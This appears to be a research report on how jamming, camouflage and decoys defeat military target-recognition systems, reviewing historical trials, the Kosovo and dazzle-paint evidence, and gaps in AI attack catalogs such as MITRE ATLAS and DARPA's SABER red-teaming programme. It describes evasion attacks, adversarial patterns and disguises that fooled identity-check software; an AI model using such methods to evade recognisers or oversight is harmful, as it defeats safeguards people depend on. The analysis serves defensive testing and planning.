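Many early heat-seeking missiles had a single detector behind a rotating mask, or reticle, with a pattern of clear and opaque areas. As the mask turned, it chopped the heat from an aircraft's engine into pulses. The timing and strength of the pulses depended on where the engine was in the seeker's view, and the missile's electronics converted the pulses into a steering command.

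An infrared jammer exploited this by adding its own pulses. A shutter in front of a very hot source made the jammer's output flicker at roughly the rate of the missile's mask. The detector measured only the total heat reaching it, so it could not separate the jammer's pulses from the engine's. The electronics then calculated a false direction, and the missile steered away from the aircraft. Unlike a flare, which burns out quickly, the jammer could run throughout a flight. This suited helicopters, which are slow and may stay in a dangerous area for a long time.

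The jammer had to match the seeker's design. The US military received the ALQ-144, a helicopter jammer of this type, in the early 1980s. By the 1991 Gulf War it was only partly effective against some of Iraq's missiles, and the military rushed an improved version into service.

An imaging seeker records where each source of heat is in the picture instead of relying on the timing of a rotating mask. A flickering lamp on an aircraft therefore appears as a changing bright spot on that aircraft and no longer produces a false direction. The lamp may make the aircraft easier to find. But a strong enough source can still dazzle the detector, so later jammers aim a laser at the approaching missile. This concentrates the power but requires a warning system to detect the missile and a turret to follow it.

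### Responses and their costs

Radar designers have responses to most of these methods, but each response adds to the radar's cost or works only against certain jammers. USAFA's *Reading — Electromagnetic Protect* covers several of the responses in the table.

| Response | How it helps | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Changing frequency between pulses | The radar escapes a spot jammer or forces it to spread its power | More complex equipment; barrage jamming still reaches every channel |
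| Changing the pulse's shape | A copy of the previous pulse no longer matches the next one | A jammer that copies each new pulse quickly enough can still match it |
| Reducing the antenna's sensitivity outside its main beam | Weakens jamming from other directions | Little help if the jammer is on or beside the target |
| Tracking the front edge of an echo | The real echo arrives before a delayed copy | A jammer that can predict the next pulse may send its copy early |
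| Separating transmitter and receiver | The opponent may not know where the silent receiver is | Two platforms to position and synchronise |
| Comparing sensors | A false radar echo gives off no heat | A second sensor, which must view the same place and has its own weaknesses |

These drawbacks are a particular problem for SAR, which combines its pulses into one image and so cannot change them arbitrarily. *Anti-jamming Method for SAR Using Joint Waveform Modulation and Azimuth Mismatched Filtering* (2023) proposes changing the transmitted signal and adapting the image processing to match. It presents this partly as an alternative to systems with several receiving channels, which are expensive to deploy and maintain.

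Textbook claims about these responses often depend on how good the jammer is. USAFA lists pulse compression, which uses a long coded pulse and a matched filter, as a defence against deceptive jamming. This works if the jammer cannot reproduce the code, but a jammer with digital memory records the whole pulse, including the code, so its copy passes through the filter like a real echo. Separating the transmitter from the receiver is not a complete defence either. Zefi, in *A deceptive jamming technique against bistatic synthetic aperture radar*, lists reduced vulnerability among the advantages of this separation, but then studies how to create false targets in such a system.

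Comparing sensors is the response to jamming that is closest to recognition, and the result depends on how the software combines the sensors' reports. Suppose a radar and a thermal camera each detect 90% of tanks, and their errors are independent. Software that requires a detection from both sensors finds 81% of the tanks. If jamming then reduces the radar's detection rate to 10%, the combined rate falls to 9%, even though the thermal camera is working normally. Software that accepts a detection from either sensor still finds 91%, but it also accepts every false object that the jammer puts into the radar image. A system could switch between these rules if it could detect when the radar was being jammed. Noise is easier to detect than good copies, which leave few signs of jamming.

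Recent work uses trained networks to tell real echoes from false ones. *AWSPNet* (2025) presents a network that combines target recognition with jamming suppression. The paper also notes that new types of deceptive jamming keep appearing. Designers of flare rejection face much the same problem.

### What the opponent needs to know

Harness and Budge assumed that the opponent knew the radar's location, timing and waveform. A noise jammer needs less information, mainly the frequency band and a rough direction, while an early infrared jammer had to approximate the rate of the seeker's mask. These are all facts about the sensor. The opponent doesn't need the recogniser's templates, features or training data, or even to know that the enemy uses recognition software.

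It is easier to establish that an opponent can use jamming than that it can exploit a particular recognition model. A radar has to transmit, so an opponent with a suitable receiver can record its pulses, but the recogniser's output normally stays within the radar owner's systems. If an army has recorded a radar's signals and owns jammers that cover its frequencies, that is good evidence that it can jam the radar, even if it has no machine learning experts. Passive sensors, such as thermal cameras and the seekers in heat-seeking missiles, reveal less because they don't transmit, and an opponent may need a captured one to study.

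A human analyst is only a limited safeguard against jamming, because the analyst works from the same corrupted data as the recogniser. Noise that buries a tank's echo hides the tank from both, and a convincing false tank appears in the image that both examine. Jamming can still fool one more than the other. An analyst would probably be suspicious of vehicles in a perfectly regular grid, but a recogniser that scores each object separately would ignore the arrangement. In a blurred image, a template classifier might reject a bright point that an analyst accepts as a vehicle.

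Traditional tests of jammers do not measure these differences. *Electronic Warfare System Test and Evaluation* lists the jam-to-signal ratio, detection range and miss distance among its measures of performance. A planner could use such results to decide which jammers to take seriously, but would still need to run the recogniser on jammed data to find out how many targets it misses or falsely reports.

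## How trustworthy is the older evidence?

The best measurements of how countermeasures affected recognisers come from trials in which no opponent could adapt. Combat involves real opponents, but the counts are poor, and the countermeasures almost always had to fool people rather than software. The table grades five kinds of evidence by how much we can learn from each about recognisers.

| Kind of evidence | Example | What the countermeasure had to fool | Did anyone know the truth? | Could either side adapt? | Value as evidence about recognisers |
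|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | The jamming equation | Nothing; an analyst calculates the effect | The analyst assumes it | No | Good for the direction of an effect, weak for its size |
| Simulation | The Janus war games | Simulated crews | Yes, by construction | Only within the model's rules | Weak, unless trials supply the inputs |
| Instrumented trial | Lincoln Laboratory's camouflage tests; the 1970–71 flare trials | An algorithm; a missile seeker | Yes | Not during the trial | Strong for the conditions tested |
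| Operational test | The 1993 decoy test | Tank crews | Yes | Both, within the test's rules | Weak, though strong for crews |
| Combat | Kosovo, 1999 | Pilots and their sensors | Rarely | Both, freely | Weak for effects, good for willingness |

Individual cases can be weaker evidence than their grade indicates. IFT-1A, a 1997 missile-defence flight, was an instrumented trial with a known mock warhead, but the contractors had given the software data on what the decoys would look like. The standard MSTAR tests also have known answers, but their training and test images are very similar.

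### From human observers to simulated battles

Analysis often takes the form of a chain of probabilities. Schilling, Farrar and colleagues (1989), in *Guide to Camouflage for Developers*, give US Army equipment designers this formula for the chance that a vehicle survives:

P(survive) = 1 − Pt × Pdil × Plgd × Pk

Pt is the chance that an enemy is active nearby. Pdil is the chance that the enemy detects, identifies and locates the vehicle, and Plgd is the chance that a weapon launches, guides and detonates properly. Pk is the chance that a hit destroys the vehicle. Multiplying invented values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 gives a 17% chance that the vehicle is destroyed. Camouflage that halves Pdil reduces this to 8%, but only if the other factors stay the same. They would change if the enemy responded by sending more patrols or firing more shots.

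The Army's study of its M60A1 tank combined a trial with a simulation. At Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland, observers searched for stationary and moving tanks, beginning at a distance of about 3 km and continuing at shorter distances. All the tanks had patterned paint, and some had extra camouflage on top. Riggs (1976), in *Effectiveness of the Camouflaged M60A1 Tank*, converted the observers' times into an acquisition rate:

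rate = (targets acquired / targets available) / time spent searching

He then used these rates in a computer model of a battle in which five American tanks defended against 25 Soviet T-62s.

The trial had covered only tanks that were not firing. A muzzle flash gives away a tank's position, and Riggs had no measurements of how much camouflage helps after that. So he ran the battles with two extreme assumptions. In half of them, firing gave the enemy a 30% chance of acquiring the tank, and camouflage made very little difference. In the other half, this chance was zero, and camouflage was extremely important. The size of the benefit therefore depended mainly on the chance of acquiring a tank from its firing, which nobody had measured.

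Riggs concluded that camouflage helped, but that its military worth could not be "conclusively established". He also warned that the results for distances under 2 km lacked firm data. The rates for stationary tanks without extra camouflage came from only 30 acquisitions.

The U.S. Army's *Guide to Camouflage for DARCOM Equipment Developers*, written for its equipment development command, lists perceptibility tests and military worth evaluation as separate kinds of test. The distinction matters because, as Riggs's results show, camouflage can clearly slow observers down and still have an uncertain effect on a battle.

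His rates are even harder to apply to a recogniser, because they measure how long a person has to search. As an invented example, suppose an observer has a 0.2% chance per second of finding a tank, and camouflage halves that chance.

| Time spent searching | Painted tanks found | Camouflaged tanks found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 11% | 6% |
| 10 minutes | 70% | 45% |

More time helps a human observer, who can look at another part of the scene or notice a detail missed earlier. A conventional recogniser that misses a tank in an image will miss it again however often it processes that image. A new image may lead to the same error if the tank and its surroundings haven't changed. We therefore can't simply convert an observer's acquisition rate into a recogniser's detection rate.

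The Army's later comparison of people and recognisers on the same images suggests that they also rely on different cues. Camouflage that hides a gun's outline might greatly hinder a person but barely affect a classifier that never used the gun. A material that slightly changes a vehicle's brightness could affect the classifier far more than the person. Riggs's study is fair evidence that the extra camouflage delayed human observers, but it doesn't show whether the camouflage would have helped against a machine.

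### The joint tests and their critics

Tests of camouflage against aircraft usually need more than one service, because the Army owns most of the tanks and the Air Force most of the attack aircraft. The US Department of Defense set up a joint test programme in 1971. GAO's *How Well Do The Military Services Perform Jointly In Combat?* (1984) reviewed the 13 tests completed between 1972 and 1981, examined three in depth, and found that all three were of poor quality.

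| Test | Purpose | Conditions that GAO criticised |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging Infrared Maverick, 1977 | To assess attacks on tanks with a heat-seeking missile | Four better-than-average pilots, mostly excellent weather, one small target area, no friendly vehicles to avoid |
| ACEVAL, 1977 | To learn how the number of aircraft affects air combat | Crews had no mission to accomplish and could retreat to a safe area |
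| TASVAL, 1979 | To assess air support against tanks in central Europe | California's terrain and climate, no simulated smoke or fire |

The Maverick test is the most relevant to target recognition. The missile's seeker formed a thermal image, which the pilot viewed on a cockpit screen. The pilot chose a target and locked the seeker on to it, so a countermeasure could work by fooling either the pilot or the seeker.

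The test plan called for the mock enemy to respond to air attack with camouflage, deception and manoeuvre, but the testers did not do this. They were also supposed to use one deliberate countermeasure on every pass, but used it on only the first two passes of each mission and timed it badly. Pilots only simulated their launches, and the test did not address problems that countermeasures might cause after launch. GAO removed classified details from the public version of its review, so readers cannot tell what some of the countermeasures were.

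The test target was also easier than the real one. An American M60 represented the Soviet T-62. The M60 was about three feet taller, and the seeker's performance depended on the target's apparent size. The test site had no snow or mud to cool the tracks, so the M60 may also have looked warmer than a T-62 would in a European winter.

The testers praised the missile's "impressive capabilities", but GAO concluded that they had probably overestimated how well it would perform in combat. GAO still considered most of the data usable, except for the temperature measurements. Pilots had to fly closer when a tank was nearly the same temperature as the ground, and their workload became a problem on overcast days. These difficulties are better evidence than the successes because they appeared even though the conditions favoured the missile.

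The ACEVAL crews adapted to the rules of the test. They had nothing to defend and a safe area nearby, so GAO judged that the results reflected their gamesmanship more than what they might do in a war. Letting both sides adapt therefore makes a test more realistic only if they have the same incentives and limits as in combat.

A poor test can also spread its errors to simulations. The officers who ran ACEVAL advised against using its results to predict large air battles, but the Air Force and the Pentagon's test office put them into computer models anyway. Decades later, missile-defence models still lacked adequate checks. In its report for fiscal 2016, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, wrote that unaccredited models had limited its quantitative assessments every year since 2010. (Accreditation is an official decision that a model is good enough for a particular use.)

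GAO traced some of the faults in the joint tests to how the Pentagon organised them. About seven people worked on the programme, each for less than 30% of their time, and most were officers on postings of two or three years. Their office reported to the part of the Pentagon that developed weapons. The services ran the tests and wrote the reports, although they had an interest in the results. GAO struggled to find documents about past tests or people who remembered them.

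GAO published its review just after Congress created the independent office that became DOT&E. GAO welcomed the office's independence but warned that independence alone would not provide expertise or resources.

The Center for Countermeasures, which the Pentagon chartered in 1972, specialises in this kind of testing. It is based at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and now reports to DOT&E. According to DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*, it tests both countermeasures and the responses to them, and plays the threat in military exercises. It can therefore test a weapon against an opponent's possible reply as well as against a fixed countermeasure. But many of its trials are much simpler than a battle. DOT&E's fiscal 2020 summary, *The Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*, lists "static" tests at a laser facility, including one with a small drone.

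The joint test most relevant to countermeasures is Joint Camouflage, Concealment and Deception, completed in 1995. It compared results before and after camouflage was added, and did so in varied settings, which avoided two of the faults GAO had criticised a decade earlier. If the same pilots flew both times, they knew the area better on the later flights, when the camouflage was in place, which should have made it look less effective than it was. A change in the weather could have affected the result in either direction. Readers cannot check either possibility without published figures.

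### Dazzle paint in the First World War

During the First World War, Britain painted many ships in sharply contrasting patterns known as dazzle. A torpedo takes time to arrive, so a submarine commander had to estimate a ship's course and distance and aim ahead of it. Norman Wilkinson, the artist usually credited with the idea, wanted the patterns to make those estimates wrong, not to hide the ships.

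Fast Company (2026) reports the following figures from a British Admiralty analysis of 1918.

| | Dazzle ships | Other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Sailings on which a ship came under attack | 1.47% | 1.12% |
| Share of torpedoed ships that sank | 43% | 54% |
| Share of torpedoed ships hit amidships | 41% | 52% |

The article does not identify the Admiralty document, so the figures are secondhand until someone checks them against the original. It also does not give the number of ships behind the percentages, and an 11-point difference could easily be due to chance in a small sample. Each group would need about 160 torpedoed ships for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

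The figures also omit the most important quantity, which is the chance that an attack hit the ship. If h is that chance, the number of ships sunk per 10,000 sailings is:

- dazzle ships: 147 × h × 0.43 = 63h
- other ships: 112 × h × 0.54 = 60h

If attacks on both groups were equally likely to hit, dazzle ships sank slightly more often. Dazzle was supposed to make hits less likely, but these figures cannot show whether it did. The lower share of hits amidships might mean that commanders aimed less accurately, but it leaves out torpedoes that missed.

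The Admiralty also did not assign the paint at random. Dazzle ships tended to be larger, which made them more attractive targets and usually harder to sink, so size alone could explain both the higher attack rate and the lower share of sinkings. Routes, speed and escorts could have differed too. The number of painted ships grew during the war, so a comparison might partly reflect changes in how navies protected shipping.

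American figures appear to favour dazzle more strongly. The American analyst Harold Van Buskirk counted 78 unpainted and 18 painted American merchant ships over 2,500 tons sunk between March and November 1918. The counts don't account for how many ships of each kind sailed. If painted ships made less than about 19% of the sailings, they sank at a higher rate than unpainted ships.

Fast Company reports that Russian forces have recently painted similar patterns on trucks to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones, but it gives no measured results. The 1918 figures are no evidence of whether the truck paint works, because dazzle was meant to make a person misjudge a ship's course, whereas the paint has to stop software from recognising a truck.

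### Kosovo in 1999

NATO aircraft attacked Yugoslav forces in Kosovo for 78 days in 1999. The Yugoslav army hid its vehicles and set out decoys, and the two sides disagreed afterwards about what the bombs had hit. In September 1999, NATO published a review of its pilots' claims. In May 2000, Newsweek reported much lower figures from an unreleased US Air Force ground survey.

| | Struck, according to NATO's review | Destroyed, according to the survey Newsweek reported |
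|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 389 | 20 |

The two counts measure different things. If a bomb damaged a tank and its crew later drove or towed it away, the tank belongs in the first count but not the second. NATO officials argued that the Yugoslav army had removed many wrecks before investigators arrived. This is plausible, but it also makes NATO's higher figures hard to check. An explosion on a cockpit video might also show a hit on a decoy or a vehicle that was already a wreck.

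Neither count would show how well the decoys worked, even if it were exactly right. An analyst would need to know how many decoys the Yugoslav army set out, how many bombs hit them, and how many of those bombs would otherwise have hit real vehicles. Decoys were also only one reason pilots missed vehicles. Many vehicles were under trees or inside buildings, and NATO aircraft usually flew high to avoid air defences.

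Kosovo is therefore good evidence that an army under air attack will use cheap concealment and decoys on a large scale. We can learn little from it about how well they work, and even less about how well they work against recognition software, because pilots chose most of the targets. In his 1994 thesis on decoys, Blanks similarly used battles as qualitative evidence and took his numbers from war games.

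### The neural network that learned the weather

A popular story describes a much simpler way to fool a recogniser. The US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network classifies the first set of photographs perfectly, including some held out of training, but fails on new ones. Someone then notices that all the tank photographs were taken in one kind of weather and all the empty scenes in another, so the network has learned to recognise sunshine instead of tanks.

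*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions of the story going back to the early 1990s, and its author found no primary source. The versions contradict each other. The tanks appear in sunshine in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 version but under clouds in one from 2008. In others, the network distinguishes American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, blamed differences in how the film was developed. The Dreyfus brothers called the story a "legend" in their 1992 version, but Hubert left out that word when he told it in a book the same year.

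*Detecting Tanks* gives two further reasons to doubt the story. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet none had come forward to say what happened. The story also lets its audience feel smarter than the experts, which helps it spread whether or not it is true.

The tank story probably began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In the 1960s, he heard a talk about a network that detected tanks and asked whether it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. People who retold the story may have turned his suggestion into an experimental result.

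There was real research of this kind. *Recognition System Design by Statistical Analysis* (Kanal and Randall, 1964) describes a two-level classifier for finding targets in aerial photographs. The first level made decisions about small areas, and the second combined those decisions. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method had worked well at finding tanks, and that the Army agency funding the project had then classified the final reports. *Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening*, a technical report now on the CIA's website, covers "tanks-versus-background" experiments with an adaptive learning program. This research shows that the story's setting is realistic, but it does not confirm that the failure happened.

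The weather is also unlikely to have misled Kanal and Randall's system. It used a Laplacian, which in its simplest form multiplies a pixel's value by four and subtracts the values of its four neighbours. A pixel of 10 surrounded by four pixels of 4 gives 40 − 16 = 24. If sunshine adds 5 to every pixel, the result is 60 − 36, which is still 24. Shadows could still have revealed the weather, and the classified reports might describe problems that Kanal did not mention. But without a document or a witness to the failure, nobody should cite the story as a test result.

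However, the mistake it describes is real, and recognisers make it when they rely on the backgrounds in the MSTAR images. Testing on images kept out of training does not reveal the problem if they come from the same collection, because they share the same accidental clues. Testers can check for it by removing the target from each image and seeing whether the score falls, or by using images that someone else collected at a different place and time.

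## What do the machine-learning attack catalogs leave out?

A planner who wants a list of threats to a recogniser will probably start with an attack catalog. The two main catalogs, ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, cover attacks on all kinds of machine learning, from chatbots to face recognition. ATLAS names decoys but has little on clutter or jamming, and its entries omit most of the facts a planner needs to decide which countermeasures to test.

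### What the catalogs are for

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) describes attacks by what the attacker does at each stage. The July 2026 edition lists 16 tactics, which are the attacker's aims, such as gathering information, gaining access to a model or causing damage, and techniques for achieving them. It also includes defences, which it calls mitigations, and case studies of real incidents and authorised exercises.

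*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional cybersecurity models do not fully capture the new kinds of attack that AI makes possible. MITRE now updates it every month. A group of banks, security firms and other companies recently helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and the project expanded its coverage of language models and AI agents, which are programs that take actions with little human oversight. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 techniques added in September 2025, nearly all of which concern agents or language models.

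NIST AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), is a taxonomy of attacks intended to give later standards and guides a common language. According to the OECD's summary, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the report covers types of machine-learning method, the stage of a system's life at which an attack takes place, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The report's keywords include evasion (making a trained model err by changing its input), data poisoning and privacy breaches.

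The goals and capabilities listed in a taxonomy describe a possible attacker and are not evidence of an actual threat. A taxonomy can define an attacker who is able to place objects in front of a camera, but an analyst still has to find out whether a particular army has such objects and would put them there.

Vassilev writes in slides on the 2025 edition that its new index allows precise references to attacks and mitigations, and that companies could use it to build products that check compliance. Such products would probably not check for countermeasures that the index omits.

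### What counts as evidence in ATLAS

Since September 2025, MITRE has given each technique one of three "maturity" levels. The examples come from the July 2026 edition.

| Level | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data |
| Demonstrated | It worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system | Physical Countermeasures; White-Box Optimization |
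| Realized | A threat actor used it in a real incident | Evade AI Model; Manual Modification |

These levels are useful because they keep readers from mistaking a laboratory result for a real attack. But they combine two different questions in one scale. "Feasible" and "Demonstrated" are about whether a technique works, while "Realized" is about whether someone has used it in a real attack. An attacker can use a technique without much success.

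One of MITRE's own case studies shows that attackers can defeat a model without defeating the system that uses it. In 2022, attackers altered the brand logos on fake websites to get past a commercial detector of such sites. The changes fooled the part that compared logos, but other parts still flagged the sites. A decoy that fools a recogniser but not the operator who checks its reports would have a similar result.

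In another case study, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021, and received at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wig in the selfie that an automated identity check compared with the licence. MITRE lists disguises among its physical countermeasures, so this case seems to justify labelling that technique "Realized" instead of "Demonstrated". However, the case is weak evidence that the disguise fooled the software, because the face in both pictures was his own and the software might have matched them without the wig.

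A level also applies to a technique across every kind of system. MITRE's entry for Evade AI Model includes malware detection and biometric authentication as examples. Its "Realized" level doesn't mean that anyone has evaded a vehicle recogniser.

### How much of the older record ATLAS covers

A few short definitions determine most of what MITRE's ATLAS covers. MITRE defines evasion as using data that "prevents an AI model from correctly identifying the contents of the data", or using a deepfake that passes for authentic data. Adversarial data are "inputs to an AI model that have been modified" to produce the effect the attacker wants. The Physical Environment Access entry covers attackers who influence the model through "access to wherever the data is being collected".

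The entry closest to this report's subject is Physical Countermeasures, which MITRE added in March 2025. It covers things that degrade the model, such as printed adversarial patterns, disguises and decoys, and things that degrade the sensor, such as laser pointers and light bulbs.

Physical Countermeasures is easy to overlook because the catalog lists it beside consumer hardware, internet domains and proxy services, as something an attacker obtains before an attack. MITRE also labels each technique by the kind of system it concerns. A vehicle recogniser is "Predictive AI", but Physical Countermeasures is labelled only "Enterprise", so a planner who looked only at "Predictive AI" techniques would miss the one that mentions decoys.

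The table shows how fully ATLAS's entries on evasion, adversarial data, physical attack and chaff data cover each countermeasure. "Covered" means an entry names the countermeasure, and "partly covered" means an entry describes something close to it or a general mechanism that would include it.

| Countermeasure | Grade | Nearest entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Partly covered | Physical Countermeasures | Disguises are there, but not nets, cover or reduced heat and radar signatures |
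| Clutter | Partly covered | Spamming AI System with Chaff Data | Extra detections are there, but not backgrounds that hide a target |
| Physical decoys | Covered | Physical Countermeasures | Types of decoy, and disguising the real target to match them |
| Noise jamming | Partly covered | Physical Countermeasures | Disrupting a sensor is there, but the examples are light sources, not radio noise |
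| Deceptive jamming | Partly covered | Physical Environment Access | Changing data during collection is there, but not false radar echoes |
| Combined measures | Absent | None | Whether one physical measure strengthens another |

"Partly covered" is a generous description of the catalog's treatment of deceptive jamming. A reader would not learn about false radar echoes from the entry, although one who already knew about them could see that they change data during collection.

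The chaff entry is named after the metal strips that aircraft drop to create false radar echoes. MITRE uses the word for data that adds detections so that analysts waste time reviewing them. This describes one use of decoys well, but not a crew parking a tank on rough ground, which can hide the tank from a contrast detector without adding detections. The entry is rated only "Feasible", although armies have long used decoys to waste an enemy's attention. That is consistent with MITRE's definitions, because those enemies were people.

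A more serious omission is how countermeasures can strengthen each other. Camouflage, for example, can make a jammer more effective. ATLAS lets a user chain techniques together, and the case study of MITRE's own attack on a face identification service combines a physical countermeasure with the use of valid accounts. But a chain only lists steps in order, without showing how one affects another.

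Part of the poor fit comes from the definition of evasion, which assumes that the object is in the data and the model misidentifies it. An adversarial pattern on a tank fits this definition, since a person would still see a tank in the same picture. MITRE notes that attackers typically limit their changes so that a person won't notice them, though avoiding notice is not always a concern. Noise jamming can remove the tank from the data. If the software then reports no tank, its output is correct for the data it received, so making the model more robust would not help.

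### Six facts a planner would need

The coverage table shows which countermeasures a planner might find in ATLAS, but deciding which to test requires more information about each. The next table lists six facts that made a large difference in the older tests, along with the information on each in the same ATLAS entries and the mitigations.

| Fact | What ATLAS offers |
|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | No field for it; some general remarks on the effort that computed attacks take |
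| Type of sensor | No field for it; one mitigation lists cameras, infrared, radar, lidar and other sensors |
| Knowledge of the model needed | Well covered for computed attacks |
| Effect on human analysts | A few remarks, such as the time that chaff data wastes |
| Use of several sensors | Covered as a defence, but not for each countermeasure |
| Time until the defender adapts | No field for it; advice to retest |

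ATLAS is strongest on what the attacker knows about the model, with separate entries for different degrees of access. In white-box optimisation, the attacker has full access to the model and computes the change to the input directly. In black-box optimisation, the attacker can only submit inputs and examine the results. In a transfer attack, the attacker works on a substitute model and hopes that the result also fools the real one. MITRE notes that black-box attacks are generally less effective and need more queries, but require much less access.

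Manual Modification comes closest to conventional countermeasures, because the attacker changes the input by hand. Even so, MITRE describes an attacker who may use knowledge of the model and keep trying changes until they can verify that one works. An army that puts a net over a tank normally gets no such feedback. Decoys and noise jammers require no knowledge of the model. A catalog should record this, because it means that keeping the model secret offers no protection against them.

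One entry for all decoys is too broad because decoys differ in cost and in the sensors they can fool. An opponent could buy more than 1,300 of the US Army's folding radar reflectors for the price of one inflatable HAWK set, but the reflectors resemble a tank only on radar.

ATLAS covers sensors more in its mitigations than in its attacks. MITRE recommends independent sensors, ideally of different kinds or in different positions, so that an attacker who disrupts one does not control the result. This is good advice, but a planner also needs to know which countermeasures affect more than one sensor. An inflatable tank with a heat source and radar reflectors may fool both an infrared sensor and a radar, and their agreement would then wrongly seem to confirm that the tank is real.

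No entry records how long defenders took to adapt to the attack. Each entry's last-modified date shows only when MITRE edited it. MITRE does address adaptation in its advice on defences, where it tells developers who clean up a model's inputs to test that method against attackers who take it into account. But in a contest like the one between flares and seekers, a test result would be of little use without a date and the versions of both sides' equipment.

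### The case for a narrow catalog

There are good reasons to keep ATLAS as it is. It is a catalog of attacks on AI, and most of the companies named as contributors are banks, software firms and similar businesses that do not expect to face radar jamming. The US Navy's handbook already gives the jamming equation, and the US Army's manual covers camouflage and decoys. Copying that material would make ATLAS longer and harder to maintain. A public catalog also can't include classified estimates of what an opponent owns.

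Many entries in MITRE's ATLAS, such as the one on attacking public-facing applications, link to the matching entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS therefore doesn't need to explain all of cybersecurity, and readers can see where to find the rest. The Physical Countermeasures entry has no link to ATT&CK, to a camouflage manual or to an electronic warfare handbook.

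Links alone would not solve the problem, though, because neither the Army's manual nor the standard measures of jammer performance cover recognition software. An editor of ATLAS can reasonably leave jamming to electronic warfare specialists, who can reasonably leave classifiers to machine-learning specialists, but then nobody covers the effect of jamming on a classifier.

The omission also matters because MITRE wants people to use the catalog to plan tests. In July 2026 it added a mitigation called AI Red Team, in which an authorized group attacks a system to find its weaknesses. MITRE tells the team to use ATLAS to identify what attackers might do, then rank the possibilities by likelihood and severity. A team that relied on ATLAS alone would leave radar noise off its list.

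The same mitigation corrects much of this. MITRE tells the team to define the attacker's access, knowledge, capabilities and resources, to account for physical attacks and human oversight, and to measure effects on the whole system as well as on the model. These instructions cover several of the six facts in the table, so MITRE is in effect telling each team to collect facts that MITRE's own entries don't record. That is sensible if the team includes someone who knows about camouflage and jamming, but a team of machine-learning specialists might not know what to ask.

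### Does defence guidance join the two?

Someone who sent a question to the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center, which does research for the US military on request, did list both kinds of countermeasure together. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) reports that the inquirer wanted to develop ATR based on machine learning and to protect US forces from an opponent's ATR, and asked which kinds of camouflage and deception work against such systems.

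In open sources, the center's experts found conventional options, such as flooding the sensor's light source, masking, retroreflectors and future types of camouflage. They also found options aimed at machine learning, such as special images that confuse it. ATLAS lacks this breadth. The inquirer clearly regarded camouflage and machine learning as part of the same subject.

The inquiry covered visible-light and infrared sensors, not SAR or radar jamming. Piner and Motes's published summary lists options but doesn't rate how well any of them works, although the question was which ones were effective. A planner could use the list to add options to a test, but not to decide which to prioritize.

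DARPA's more ambitious project, *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), starts from the distinction between natural variation and deliberate attack, which also troubled the testers of older recognisers. Much of the work on making AI reliable has dealt with natural differences between training and use, such as a changing environment.

DARPA also acknowledges that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to military operations. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence (AI)*, nobody had reported a way to assess deployed military AI for vulnerability to such attacks under operational conditions.

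SABER is meant to fill that gap. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for tools and techniques that a red team could use to assess AI-enabled ground and air systems in operational settings. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes the aim as building a model team and supplying it with tools. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) confirms that the programme concentrates on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify or detect things, and not on language models. Vehicle recognisers are discriminative, so SABER is much closer to ATR than most recent additions to ATLAS are.

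Whether SABER will test conventional countermeasures is less clear. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) mentions electronic warfare in its headline, but the dangers it lists all come from machine-learning research: poisoned training data, adversarial patches and stolen models. However, DARPA also accepts attacks on the wider system, such as tampering with the software environment in which a model runs, so the programme is not confined to changes in the model's input. A red team with that much freedom could use a jammer or an ordinary net. It should, because otherwise nobody could tell whether an expensive computed patch achieves more than the net.

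So the two subjects have been brought together only partly. The 2021 inquiry covers both kinds of countermeasure but has no published measurements. SABER is meant to produce measurements, but the attacks it lists are mainly computed ones. Testers don't have to follow either one, because SABER is a research programme and the inquiry was a response to one person's question.

### A model entry for a physical decoy

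A better entry would separate evidence about the opponent from evidence about the system under test. In the example below, a drone with a thermal camera uses a recogniser to mark possible tanks, and an operator checks every report. The test results are invented, but the history and prices are real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Countermeasure | Decoy tanks placed near real ones |
| Error sought | False alarms |
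| System under test | One version of the recogniser, with a thermal camera and an operator |
| Knowledge of the model needed | None, though it helps to know the type of sensor |
| Evidence that opponents can use it | Good that an army can: the US Army fielded about 1,200 tank decoys. Nothing yet on the opponent in question |
| Evidence that opponents would use it | Good for decoys against aircraft: the Yugoslav army set them out in Kosovo in 1999. That case is not evidence of use against recognition software |
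| Evidence of effect on the recogniser | It accepted 80 of 200 decoy images (40%) and 160 of 200 tank images (80%) |
| Evidence of effect on the operator | The operator rejected 50 of the 80 accepted decoys and 16 of the 160 accepted tanks |
| Match between tested decoys and the opponent's | Unknown, because the testers used their own |
| Cost | About $3,500 to $6,250 per decoy in US figures from 1987 to 1994 |
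| Effect with a second sensor | Not tested |
| Effect with other countermeasures | Not tested |
| Adaptation | Not tested; repeat if the software or the decoy changes |

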